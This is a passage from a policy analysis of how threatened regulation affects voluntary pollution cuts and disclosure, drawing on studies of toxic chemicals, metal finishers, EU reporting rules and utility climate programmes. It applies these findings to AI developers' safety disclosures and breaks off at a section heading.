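The investor in this model can rely on a regulator, but people who live near a polluting factory usually have to organise and lobby before anyone will pass a law for them. Organising is costly, and companies can take advantage of that. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a three-stage game. Companies first choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers, who dislike both pollution and high prices, then decide whether to pay the cost of organising. If they do, they and the companies lobby against each other over how much more the companies must cut. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

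In a simplified version, suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, each worth $1 million to the residents. If lobbying for the law would cost them $4 million, the industry can keep them from lobbying by cutting 6 units voluntarily, because the remaining 4 units are worth no more than the lobbying would cost. If lobbying costs only $1 million, the industry has to cut 9 units. If it costs more than $10 million, the residents won't lobby even if the industry cuts nothing.

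Maxwell and colleagues therefore expect voluntary action to increase as organising gets cheaper for residents, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, deterring the residents may cost the industry more than fighting them, so it may stop trying. They warn that a government that subsidises consumer groups could accidentally have this effect.

Consumers usually benefit when companies deter a law by voluntarily cutting pollution. Maxwell and colleagues prove that this leaves consumers better off than if the companies had done nothing and consumers had lobbied, assuming that lobbying by one side does not greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works. The voluntary cuts give consumers a better starting point from which they could still lobby for more, so they forgo lobbying only if they are content with what they have. But the proof compares deterrence with lobbying, which produces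 weaker pollution rules than would be best for society because each consumer is tempted to leave the lobbying to others, and voluntary action may be weaker still.

Companies have the same temptation. An industry that can coordinate will deter laws that its members would not deter separately, so Maxwell and colleagues argue that competition authorities should let companies agree on pollution cuts. The American chemical industry coordinated in this way after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Its trade association made members commit to Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, partly to forestall new regulation (Thomas Lyon, *Regulation*, 2003).

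Lyon also describes a company whose voluntary action encouraged regulation. In 1988 DuPont, the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. This showed governments that a phase-out was affordable, and by 1990 they had agreed to one. DuPont was ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes and gained the most from the phase-out. An AI developer that publishes thorough test results could similarly make a mandate more likely by showing legislators that other developers could do the same.

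### The test on toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. American factories released 40% less of them in 1992 than in 1987. If the threat of regulation was responsible, releases should have been lower in states where residents could organise more easily.

The researchers measured the threat by the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per thousand residents of each state in each year. They compared this with the amount of the chemicals released per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. A simple comparison could mislead, because pollution may affect who joins an environmental group or who lives in a state. The researchers therefore used two-stage least squares. They first predicted membership from characteristics such as education and voting in the 1988 presidential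 election, then related the predicted membership to releases, allowing for income, population, land area and other differences.

One additional member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate 0.018 lower, or about 5% below the average of 0.357. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand, so one more would be a large increase. The published article, *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), also concludes that a greater threat reduced releases.

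The effect is small compared with the general decline in the release rate, which fell by 0.033 a year, or about 9% of the average, after allowing for membership and the other factors. Most of the improvement was therefore common to the states, so differences in membership cannot explain it. A nationwide threat of regulation or better technology might.

The method also works only if education and voting affect releases solely through membership in environmental groups. This is doubtful, since a state with more graduates may attract newer factories or elect officials who enforce other environmental laws more strictly.

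Embarrassment is another possible cause. In 1986 Congress required factories to report their toxic releases, and the government published the first figures in 1989. Maxwell and colleagues argue that the figures made it easier for residents to organise and so increased the threat of regulation. But two of the three researchers, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), later emphasised the public relations problems that the reports caused for large polluters such as Dow and Monsanto, which then began to cut their releases. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, they found little sign that a substantial threat of regulation lay behind the government's voluntary programmes on toxic chemicals. Officials they interviewed said the government tended to use such programmes when it lacked the legal authority to do more.

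Whatever the cause, these companies were cutting pollution voluntarily, but a mandate forced them to disclose it. The test therefore does not show that a regulatory threat improves voluntary reports.

### Bargaining under a threat

A company can also negotiate with the government directly. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter that try to reach an agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail. In the model, when there is only one company, some agreement always benefits both sides. Suppose a law would cost the company $10 million and has a 50% chance of passing. A company that cares only about its expected cost would accept an agreement costing up to $5 million, or up to $8 million if the chance of a law rose to 80%. The regulator may accept less than the law would deliver, because the law is uncertain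 and an agreement can save administrative costs.

In Segerson and Miceli's model, a more likely law generally leads to a larger cut in pollution, and a sufficiently likely one can lead to the cut that is best for society, but doesn't always. With several companies, free-riding makes an agreement less likely but need not prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study an industry that must meet a joint target to avoid an emissions tax. They find that a subgroup of companies still has an incentive to take part, even though the others benefit without doing the work, as with Alder and Birch.

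A more likely law does not always lead to more voluntary action, though. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) returns to the case where the industry tries to keep an environmental group from lobbying, but assumes that lobbying may fail. To illustrate the result with the 10-unit law, suppose that lobbying costs $1 million, that each unit of pollution is steadily harder to cut than the last, and that cutting all 10 units would cost the industry $5 million.

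| Chance that the law passes if the group lobbies | Voluntary cut needed to deter the group | Cost of that cut | Average cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 units | $0.6 million | $0.8 million | Cuts 3.3 units |
| 40% | 7.5 units | $2.8 million | $2.0 million | Nothing |
| 90% | 8.9 units | $4.0 million | $4.5 million | Cuts 8.9 units |

At 15%, the group has little interest in lobbying, so a small cut is enough to dissuade it. At 40%, the group is keen to lobby but may well lose, so the industry would rather risk a law than cut voluntarily. At 90%, the industry will almost certainly have to cut anyway and can save a little by acting first. If AI companies reason in the same way, a bill that gains support in Congress could temporarily reduce what they disclose voluntarily.

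### Applying the models to AI safety

Suijs and Wielhouwer assume that the regulator knows exactly how accurate each report will be. A fund's investors can estimate accuracy by comparing its past reports with the returns that followed. But a developer's statement that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon may never be tested this way, because catastrophes are rare and a wrong statement may go unnoticed for years. Regulators have to judge AI disclosures by features they can see, such as length, detail and the number of tests.

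Companies can improve those features without making the report more accurate. In the example with the 30-cent law, one company has to reach 91% accuracy. If Alder's report is only 60% accurate but looks 91% accurate to the regulator, the regulator drops the law. The investor then earns 89.6 cents per dollar, which is more than the 80 cents they would earn without any threat but less than the 119.6 cents they would earn under the law, after costs. So if companies can satisfy the regulator with a report that only looks thorough, the threat may improve disclosure a little while letting them avoid a law that would have improved it much more.

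The model also assumes that companies honour their disclosure policies, so once Alder has chosen how accurate its reports will be, it cannot suppress a bad one or make it sound better. Real AI companies can do both, and they can also weaken a commitment later, as xAI and Google DeepMind have done. An agreement with the government does not solve this problem, since Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House.

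Maxwell and colleagues similarly assume that a voluntary cut in pollution is binding, for example because the company has built it into its production technology. They note that a non-binding cut would have no strategic effect. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment has little reason to remove it once a bill fails, but an AI developer can quickly rewrite its safety framework. Legislators who expect this should give little weight to promises, and a company that wants to deter legislation would have to offer something harder to withdraw, such as a long contract that gives an outside evaluator the right to publish.

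Companies may be less likely to break a promise because legislators can respond by reviving the bill. But the threat would have to last as long as the promise matters, and Congress may move on to other subjects before then.

The third assumption is that investors are the ones who need the information. In the model, it is valuable to them because they can act on it by moving money from one company to another or into a bond. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe are not customers and have no such choice, so they benefit from disclosure only if someone else acts on it, such as a regulator who delays a dangerous release or a large customer who demands better safeguards.

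This makes γ, the value of full disclosure, very hard to estimate. A legislator who believes a disclosure law would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points should value it at $1 billion a year. A colleague who believes the reduction would be a hundred times smaller should value it at $10 million. If the law costs $100 million a year, only the first legislator's threat to pass it is credible. Companies therefore have to guess whose view of the risk will prevail, which is partly why the credibility of a federal AI law is so hard to judge.

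The difference between an investor and the public matters most for free-riding. One accurate report can be enough for an investor, because news about Alder also helps the investor decide whether to back Birch. In the 40% example, one company alone deters most of the laws that companies can deter. But a thorough system card from Anthropic gives almost no evidence about whether a model from xAI is safe, and an accident with either model could harm the same people. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that good disclosure by one or two companies can sometimes be enough for a financial regulator. A regulator protecting the public would need disclosure from the least careful AI developer as well as the leading ones, and the least careful developer probably has the most to hide.

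## Preparing early for a law that seems likely

A company that expects a disclosure law to pass regardless of what it does has to decide when to start complying, not how much disclosure would prevent the law. Starting early lets it spread the cost over several years and make its first mistakes before a regulator can fine it for them. If it waits, it may have only a few months to set up everything the law requires, while competing for staff with the other companies the law covers.

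Suppose an AI developer expects a law that would make it publish test results with every new model. It could build the testing and reporting system over 18 months for $6 million, or wait until the law passes and build it in a rush for $10 million. Waiting would cost an average of $5 million if the law had a 50% chance of passing and $8 million if it had an 80% chance, so the developer should start now only if the chance is above 60%.

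The system may be useful even if no law passes. If it would still be worth $2 million to the developer, perhaps because large customers ask for test results, the break-even point drops to 50%. Uncertainty about what the law will say raises the break-even point. A one-in-four chance of having to redo $4 million of early work to fit the final wording would raise it from 60% to about 67%. A developer facing that risk might build only what any version of the law would require, such as a team to run the tests, and leave the rest until the text is settled.

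### How preparing differs from deterring

A company that wants to deter a law does only enough to make legislators lose interest in it. In the earlier pollution example, an industry facing a law that would cut 10 units of pollution could keep residents from lobbying by cutting 6. A company preparing for the same law would work towards all 10. Preparation should therefore bring a company's disclosures close to the bill's standard, but not beyond it. If the bill is weak, companies have little to prepare for.

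Free-riding is also much less of a problem. A company benefits when a competitor deters a law, but it needs its own reporting system to comply with one. Companies that are sure to be covered and furthest below the standard have the most work to do, so their disclosure should improve the most.

If the law then fails, a company that was only trying to deter it can immediately scale back its voluntary efforts. A company that was preparing for the law has already paid for its system, so it only has to consider the running costs. The developer in the example would keep its $6 million system if it was worth more each year than it cost to run. A company is less likely to keep an AI testing system than factory equipment, because a developer has to test every new model, and each bad result gives it a new reason to stop publishing.

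A company can prepare for a disclosure law without disclosing anything early. It can run the tests, draft the report and have its lawyers check it, then keep it private until the law applies. It might publish sooner to please customers or to get comments on a trial version. But until the law takes effect, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has prepared.

### A threatened rule for metal finishers

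Pollution is easier to track than private preparation, and few researchers have measured how companies respond to a specific threatened rule. In *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009) measured this response among American metal finishers, which plate and coat metal parts. Most are small, privately owned companies with a single plant.

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the wastewater that metal-finishing plants discharge. It proposed a stricter version in 2001 and argued against exempting metal finishers. In February 2003 it exempted them because its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the independent plants that finish metal for other companies. Metal finishers had by then faced the threat of these limits for about eight years.

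For much of that time they could also join a voluntary programme, the Strategic Goals Program, which the EPA and several trade associations launched at the end of 1997. Participants promised to meet seven goals by 2002, including a 90% cut in releases of organic toxic chemicals and a 50% cut in water use. In return they got free environmental audits, technical help and interns to fill in the paperwork. They measured their progress from 1992, so a plant could count cuts it had made years before joining.

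Brouhle and colleagues studied 199 plants, 65 of which had joined the programme before 2000. They compared each plant's toxic air emissions in 1995–96 with those in 2002–03. The threatened rule covered wastewater, but about 89% of the plants reported no releases to surface water, so the researchers used air emissions instead. They argue that the same solvents, acids and metals cause both kinds of pollution, so a plant that replaces a chemical to clean up its wastewater will probably clean up its air as well.

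Average emissions fell by 49% between 1995 and 2003, with declines of 7% among participants and 56% among the other plants. This comparison is unfair to the programme because participants started with much lower emissions and a few very dirty plants account for most of the decline among the others. It also depends on the starting year, since participants' emissions fell by 30% between 1996 and 2003.

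To make a fairer comparison, Brouhle and colleagues predicted each plant's chance of joining from characteristics such as its location, size and membership of the main trade association. Association members were 38 percentage points more likely to join. The researchers then tested whether plants with a higher predicted chance of joining had cut their emissions more, allowing for differences in starting emissions, past inspections and other factors.

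The study measured the regulatory threat by the share of a plant's emissions from chemicals the proposed rule would cover. A plant that reduced this share over the period became less vulnerable to the rule. The table converts the main estimates into percentages. Each figure shows how much a plant's emissions differed from those of an otherwise similar plant at the end of the period.

| Period | Plant 10 percentage points more likely to join the programme | Plant whose regulated share fell by 10 percentage points |
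|---|---|---|
| Whole period (1995–96 to 2002–03) | 13% lower, not statistically significant | 27% lower |
| First half (to 1999–2000) | 21% higher | 34% lower |
| Second half (from 1999–2000) | 26% lower | 18% lower |

Over the whole period, the programme had no statistically significant effect in any version of the analysis. The threat measure was significant in every version. The researchers also checked whether the relationship between the threat measure and emissions differed in plants that were likely to join the programme, and found no significant difference. They concluded that the programme alone was not an effective substitute for the threat of regulation.

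The results for the two halves are more favourable to the programme. In the first half, plants that were likely to join cut emissions less than others, though not significantly so when the researchers counted only stack and vent emissions. In the second half, they cut more than others. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that participants may have responded to the stricter proposal of 2001, or that they had already made the easy cuts and needed time to learn how to make harder ones. Participants had also promised to meet their goals by 2002, and this deadline may have contributed.

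### A threat measure that is partly an outcome

The finding about the threat is weaker than it looks, because a plant's regulated share depends on its own emissions. Suppose a plant emits 1,000 pounds of regulated chemicals and 1,000 pounds of others. It then loses a customer whose orders used the regulated chemicals, and its regulated emissions fall to 500 pounds. Its regulated share drops from 50% to 33%, and its total emissions drop by a quarter. In the analysis, this plant looks as if it responded to the threat, even if its owner didn't know about the proposed rule.

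The reverse case causes the same problem. If a plant wins an order that doubles its regulated emissions, both its regulated share and its total emissions rise, which strengthens the statistical link. The researchers had no data on how much each plant produced, so they could not remove these cases. They acknowledge assuming that changes in output were unrelated to joining the programme, which helps with the result for the programme but doesn't address the problem with the threat measure.

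However, the estimate would have had the opposite sign if plants had mostly cut their unregulated chemicals, because their regulated shares would have risen while their total emissions fell. So the study does show that total emissions changed together with emissions of the chemicals the rule would have covered. The threat is a plausible explanation, but a cheap substitute for one of those chemicals could have had the same effect.

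A better test would be whether plants with a higher regulated share in 1995–96, before they had much time to respond, later cut emissions more. Brouhle and colleagues used this earlier share only to predict which plants would join the programme. Plants with a higher share were more likely to join, but the relationship was statistically significant only in a smaller sample of 166 plants. The researchers got similar results in the emissions analysis with a second threat measure, the change in a plant's regulated emissions, but that is even more clearly an outcome.

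Even if the estimate is right, the threat measure explains little of the average plant's improvement. The average regulated share fell by only 3 percentage points, which corresponds to about 9% lower emissions. The 9% is not strictly comparable with the 49% fall in average emissions, which depends heavily on the dirtiest plants. A threat could also have pushed every plant to cut all its emissions by the same proportion, which would leave the regulated shares unchanged. To detect that, the researchers would have needed similar plants that faced no threat.

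### Preparing, deterring or both

Brouhle and colleagues write that the plants may have cut emissions either to avoid regulation or to prepare for it. *A Strategic Goals Update* (2003), an article in the trade journal *Plating & Surface Finishing*, listed a "regulatory quid pro quo" among the industry's aims for the programme, in which companies would voluntarily go beyond the law in exchange for more flexible regulation. According to the *Regulations Report* of the National Metal Finishing Resource Center, which tracked participants' progress, the industry's representatives defended the industry before the EPA partly by pointing to improvements they credited to the programme.

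Different people can hold the two motives. A trade association can cite its members' improvements to argue against a rule while the plant managers making those improvements are preparing for it. In most versions of the analysis, members of the main association, the companies closest to the lobbying, cut their emissions less than non-members did.

The 2003 exemption is a small test of whether plants keep up their preparations after a law is cancelled. The EPA announced it in February, yet average emissions in the 199 plants were 18% lower in 2003 than in 2002. Plants did not immediately go back to dirtier methods, as they might have if the threat of a law had been their only reason for using cleaner ones. But the study ends in 2003, and one year is too short to show whether the reductions would last, especially for plants that had already bought new equipment.

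The programme's reporting system did last longer. Some years later, the resource center was still collecting data and sending companies report cards on their progress, according to Sector Strategies' *Metal Finishing*, a later EPA programme's web page that mentions a 2006 report. This is weak evidence that companies would keep paying for a system of their own, because a shared database that someone else maintains costs them little to use.

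Like the earlier test on toxic chemicals, the metal-finishing study concerns pollution that companies already had to report by law.

### Pressure on companies to disclose clean-up costs

In the early 1990s, the SEC put pressure on American companies over how they disclosed environmental liabilities. Under the Superfund law, companies could owe large sums for cleaning up old toxic waste sites. They already had to tell investors about significant liabilities, but the accounting rules let them be quite vague. According to *Nothing But The Whole Truth*, an article in the trade magazine Waste360, a company could once satisfy the law by noting that it was involved in "a number of remedial actions to clean up hazardous wastes". An investor could not tell from this whether the company owed $1 million or $1 billion.

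In a speech in October 1992, an SEC official called for staff to examine carefully whether companies were disclosing enough about the cost of complying with clean air law. The following year, SEC staff issued a bulletin explaining how they interpreted the accounting rules. They later said they issued it because companies had been following different practices and some had not made the full size of their liabilities clear. The SEC was therefore threatening to enforce an existing duty more strictly, and companies had about eight months between the speech and the bulletin to improve their disclosures.

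The threat was unusually easy to back up because the EPA knew which companies were responsible for which waste sites and shared information with the SEC, whose staff could then spot a company that had left something out. One company told Waste360 that the SEC had "put us through the wringer about our lack of disclosure". No government agency has a comparable list of the safety tests that AI models have failed.

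However, *Environmental Commitments and Liabilities of U.S. Corporations* (1994) reviewed the annual reports of 645 large companies and found that most disclosed nothing about environmental issues, while the others tended to give limited information. Some of the companies that disclosed nothing may have had no significant liabilities to report. The review also covers too short a time to show whether disclosure was improving.

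Alciatore and Callaway Dee (2006), in *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry*, followed oil companies for longer. The companies disclosed more about the environment as regulatory pressure increased during the 1990s, but those that disclosed the least in 1989 still tended to in 1998. If the companies had been preparing to meet a common standard, the ones furthest behind should have caught up. The result fits better with companies keeping their old habits and each adding a little more, although the gap may have narrowed without changing the order.

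The oil study also cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the mandate. The bulletin came out in 1993 and further accounting guidance followed in 1996, so by 1998 companies were responding to rules already in place. Public anger about pollution gave companies another reason to disclose more, and Alciatore and Callaway Dee mention threats to the oil companies' legitimacy alongside regulatory pressure.

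### European companies before the 2014 directive took effect

The European Union gave companies more time and a definite date. In April 2014 it passed a directive requiring large listed companies to publish annual reports on matters such as the environment, human rights and the treatment of employees. Göttingen University's *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* explains that the reports had to describe a company's policies, the outcomes of those policies and the company's main risks. The first reports would cover the financial year 2017.

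Companies that acted in 2015 or 2016 could no longer prevent the directive, because it had already passed. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that companies covered by the directive began increasing their corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities before it took effect. The increase was concentrated in companies that had previously done little CSR and reported little about it. This is what we would expect if companies were preparing, since those companies had the most work to do before their first report.

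A company that starts from a low base also has more room to improve, and may have been catching up with its competitors anyway. Fiechter and colleagues ran tests that made them more confident that the directive caused the change, rather than a general European trend. They also checked whether companies were only trying to look better, and concluded from measures such as new initiatives that the increase was real.

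Their result is about what companies did, and only indirectly about what they published. A company that must soon describe its human rights policy has a reason to adopt one first, and an AI developer that expects to publish its safety tests may similarly run more of them. If so, a threatened disclosure law could improve safety before it improves disclosure, and a researcher who read only the published documents would miss this early effect.

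Companies also began to write more about climate risk around this time. *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (2021) used software to count references to climate risk in the annual reports of 337 European companies over 20 years. The number began to rise sharply around 2015, after the directive had passed but before it applied. Much of the increase was in references to transition risks, the costs a company could face as the economy moves away from fossil fuels.

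The researchers think public policy probably played a part, but the timing cannot show which policy did. European governments introduced several measures to encourage or require climate reporting from 2015, and countries adopted the Paris climate agreement in December of that year. A count of references also measures coverage at best, since a company could mention climate risk ten times without saying how much money it might lose.

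It is even harder to tell whether these reports came close to the directive's standard, because that standard was loose. Companies could choose any recognised national or international reporting framework, and the EU gave member states little guidance on enforcement. Even a company that prepared fully for such a law could therefore publish a vague report.

European companies also had nearly three years between the directive's adoption and the first financial year it covered, while developers had only three months under SB 53. Three months is long enough to rewrite a safety framework, but probably too short to set up a new testing programme or hire an independent auditor, unless a developer had started while the bill was pending.

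### When a promised mandate shrinks

If companies disclose early to prepare for a law, some of that disclosure should continue after the government abandons the law. The SEC's climate rule, proposed in March 2022, looks like a good test. It would have required all listed companies to report the greenhouse gases they emitted directly and those from the energy they bought. Many would also have had to report emissions from their suppliers and customers, known as Scope 3, if these were significant or if the company had set a target for them.

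Companies then had two years to prepare without knowing the final terms. *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures* (2025) points out that Scope 3 was especially uncertain. The SEC left it out of the final rule in March 2024, so a company that had spent those two years collecting data from its suppliers had done work the rule did not require.

Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026) reports that the SEC suspended the rest of the rule on April 4, 2024, less than a month after adopting it, because opponents had challenged it in court. It stopped defending the rule in March 2025. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule entirely, saying it exceeded the agency's legal authority. The rule never took effect, according to Fenwick's *SEC Launches Formal Rulemaking to Scrap Climate-Related Disclosure Requirements*.

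A company that had prepared for the rule might still need its reporting system, though. Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that California would require many large companies doing business there to report certain emissions by August 10, 2026, whatever the SEC did. New York, New Jersey, Illinois, Colorado and Washington were considering similar laws. A large company that published its emissions in 2026 may therefore have been complying with California's law. The relevant companies for this question are those that prepared for the federal rule but face no other mandate, and they are probably smaller and less closely watched.

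Investors do not seem confident that companies will keep publishing voluntarily. Chemnick (2026), in *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, reported that managers of public pension funds objected to the SEC's plan because a mandate provides valuable information that is not always available otherwise. The managers were arguing for a rule they wanted, but they also use these disclosures and should know where the gaps are.

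An earlier drop in voluntary climate reporting also suggests that companies can stop disclosing. Each year CDP, a nonprofit, asks companies to fill in a questionnaire about their emissions and climate plans. *Chitchat with AI* (2025) found that participation fell sharply around 2017 and 2018, particularly in the United States, China and Brazil. A weaker threat of regulation is one possible reason, and the researchers mention changing political attitudes. But CDP also introduced a more demanding questionnaire in 2018, which could explain why participation fell in three countries with such different politics.

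The European Union has created a cleaner test by cutting back a mandate it had already adopted. In 2022 it passed a stricter successor to the 2014 directive, to apply from the financial year 2024 (Kosi and Relard, 2023). The largest companies published their first reports under the new directive in 2025. That April, the EU gave companies due to start in 2026 or 2027 two more years. In December its negotiators agreed to drop the duty for companies with at most 1,000 employees or at most €450 million in annual turnover.

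Many of the companies that escaped the reporting requirement had known since 2022 that they would have to report, so they had good reason to start preparing. A researcher could compare their later reports with the detailed standards they had expected to meet. If they were preparing, those that had already built reporting systems should publish more than similar companies that had not. But some may publish for other reasons. A large customer that still has to report may ask its suppliers for data, and a company that was given two more years may expect the requirement to return.

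Cutting back a mandate may also change how companies respond to the next proposed one. In the example of the $6 million reporting system, early preparation pays only if the law has at least a 60% chance of taking effect. A company that prepared for the SEC's rule or the European directive before it was cut back has reason to estimate a lower chance next time, particularly if its competitors saved money by waiting. AI developers could draw the same lesson if they prepare for strict state laws and Congress then replaces those laws with a weaker federal one.

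## Joining a programme without changing much

Legislators deciding whether to drop a threatened law will look at how much of the industry has joined a voluntary programme. Each company that signs therefore strengthens the industry's case against the law, even if that company does nothing after signing.

Suppose a law would cost each of ten companies $10 million. Legislators will drop it if at least eight of the companies join a voluntary programme and the industry as a whole makes progress. Taking part properly costs a company $4 million. Six companies do so, which is enough progress to satisfy the legislators, but the programme still needs two more members. A seventh company could also take part properly for $4 million. It could stay out and hope that others join, but campaigners would name it as a laggard, which might cost it $1 million in lost business. Or it could sign up, send in a short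 report each year and change nothing else, which would cost it $100,000.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) calls this last choice symbolic cooperation. A symbolic participant joins the programme and gets some of the credit but contributes little. Earlier theories mostly assumed that companies that joined a joint effort would contribute and that free-riders would stay out. The companies doing the work may put up with symbolic participants, because quitting in protest would draw attention to the programme's weakness and might revive the threat of a law.

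### Toxic chemicals and the 33/50 programme

The EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme, started in 1991, targeted the 17 toxic chemicals that Maxwell and colleagues studied. Its goals were to cut releases from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Coglianese and Nash (2016) write in *Motivating Without Mandates* that the EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of these chemicals under the Clean Air Act. They therefore see a real threat behind the programme, while Lyon and Maxwell found little sign of a substantial one.

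Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that the EPA invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 accepted. Large polluters were more likely to accept, so the 13% of companies that joined accounted for 59% of releases in 1990. Joining was easy. Participants had to file a plan for cutting their releases, and more than 82% of them set a specific target, but the EPA could not penalise a company for missing it.

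The programme also counted cuts that companies had made before it existed. In Innes and Sam's sample of manufacturers, participants had cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, more than half the cut they needed for the 1992 goal. But companies that stayed out had cut theirs by 35.5%, so participants can't have joined only to claim credit for old cuts.

Between 1990 and 1996, releases fell by 59% among participants and by 43% among the other companies. The decline among the other companies could mean that most of the improvement would have happened without the programme, or that the threat of regulation also affected companies that never joined. An international treaty was already forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

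Researchers disagree about how much difference joining made. Khanna and Damon concluded in 1999 that it reduced releases. Coglianese and Nash report their estimate as about 28%, while Innes and Sam report it as less than 19%. Gamper-Rabindran found in 2006 that in most industries participants did no better than other companies. In the chemical industry, the apparent benefit disappeared when the two ozone-depleting chemicals were excluded. In 2007, Vidovic and Khanna concluded that participants had made most of their cuts before the programme began.

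Innes and Sam's estimate is the most favourable. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and corrected for the possibility that companies already inclined to cut pollution were more likely to join. They estimate that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, with at least 70% of that cut coming in 1992.

This estimate is probably too high, because it is based on pounds released, weighted by toxicity, and the average participant released nearly eight times as much as the average non-participant. If every company had cut its releases by the same percentage, participants would still have cut far more pounds, and the analysis could credit the difference to the programme. The gap is smaller in percentage terms, with participants in the sample cutting their releases by 50% between 1991 and 1995 and non-participants by 34%.

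Innes and Sam also found a private reward for joining. They estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections of a participant's factories by 37% in one version of their analysis and 26% in another, even though the EPA said that participation would not affect how it enforced the law. The 37% excludes the effect of lower pollution, which reduced inspections by only about another 6%. If these estimates are right, inspectors rewarded companies much more for signing up than for polluting less.

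But many participants did change how they worked. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) studied about 12,000 plants and found that those whose parent companies had joined were more likely to adopt almost every kind of pollution control while the programme ran. The increases ranged from 9% to 35%. One participant, the manufacturer Eaton, set out to replace the toxic solvents it used to clean metal parts.

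The EPA preferred this kind of prevention to treating waste afterwards, but it counted all cuts equally. Participants shifted towards treatment, the EPA's least preferred method. After the programme ended in 1995, they remained more likely than other plants to recycle or treat their waste, but not more likely to prevent it. Many companies therefore did more than sign up, but they chose methods that suited them better than they suited the EPA.

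### Early and late joiners among electric utilities

Delmas and Montes-Sancho developed their account of symbolic cooperation by studying the Climate Challenge, a programme for American electric utilities that ran from 1995 to 2000. In 1993 President Clinton had committed the country to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the administration was looking into a system of tradable emission limits. Utilities produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide, so they had a lot to lose from such limits. Their trade association helped create the programme, and the Department of Energy said on its website that voluntary action "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

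Each utility chose its own target and reported its progress to the department every year. The department did not penalise utilities that missed their targets, and a utility could leave at any time. By 2000, utilities had signed 124 agreements, and the signatories accounted for about 60% of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions.

In an early evaluation, *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities*, Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000) studied the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains. They found that participants did not cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants from 1995 to 1997. Two years is a short time to change how a utility generates electricity, so the result could have been premature.

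Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed 132 utilities until 2000 and grouped the participants by when they joined. Sixty-two signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after helping to negotiate the programme's rules. Another 21 signed between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined.

The early joiners were under more political pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental protection, and they spent more dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the largest sellers in their state. Many had invested in pollution controls before the programme began, so they stood to gain if a future law gave credit for early action.

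The political pressure on late joiners did not differ significantly from the pressure on utilities that stayed out, and late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than either of the other groups. The threat of a law is therefore a poor explanation for why they joined, and embarrassment is a better one. About nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

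Late joiners also had little reason to think the programme depended on them. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had pledged cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had promised at the 1992 environmental summit.

To compare results, Delmas and Montes-Sancho predicted each utility's chance of joining early, joining late or staying out. They then related these predictions to the utility's carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity, allowing for its use of fossil fuels and other differences. Emissions averaged 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996.

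| Group | Emissions per megawatt-hour, compared with non-participants |
|---|---|
| All participants | 0.06 tons lower, not statistically significant |
| Early joiners | 0.49 tons lower, statistically significant |
| Late joiners | 0.19 tons higher, not statistically significant |

The figure for early joiners is too large to take literally. For an average utility, it implies emissions 70% lower by 2000, and few utilities could replace that much of their generation in four years. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe it as a 14.1% decrease, which seems to be the 70% divided by five years. The analysis relates participation to the level of a utility's emissions, not to the change since before the programme, so some of the gap may predate the programme. The study is better evidence of which utilities joined early than of how much they cut their emissions.

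The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) calculated that utilities' carbon dioxide emissions rose by 20% between 1990 and 1999, so the industry as a whole did not come close to the 1990 level. The increase does not prove that participants did nothing, because total emissions also depend on how much electricity people use. But it does show that the number of agreements was a poor guide to emissions.

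WasteWise, a programme on solid waste, had a similar problem with late joiners, in this case with disclosure. Participants were supposed to send the EPA annual reports. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) describes research showing that companies that joined late were less likely to submit the reports, as were companies that had joined because it was free.

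Symbolic participants would probably do more harm in AI than among utilities, because a careful AI developer cannot make up for a careless one the way a utility that cuts extra carbon dioxide can make up for one that cuts none.

### Reporting reductions while emissions rose

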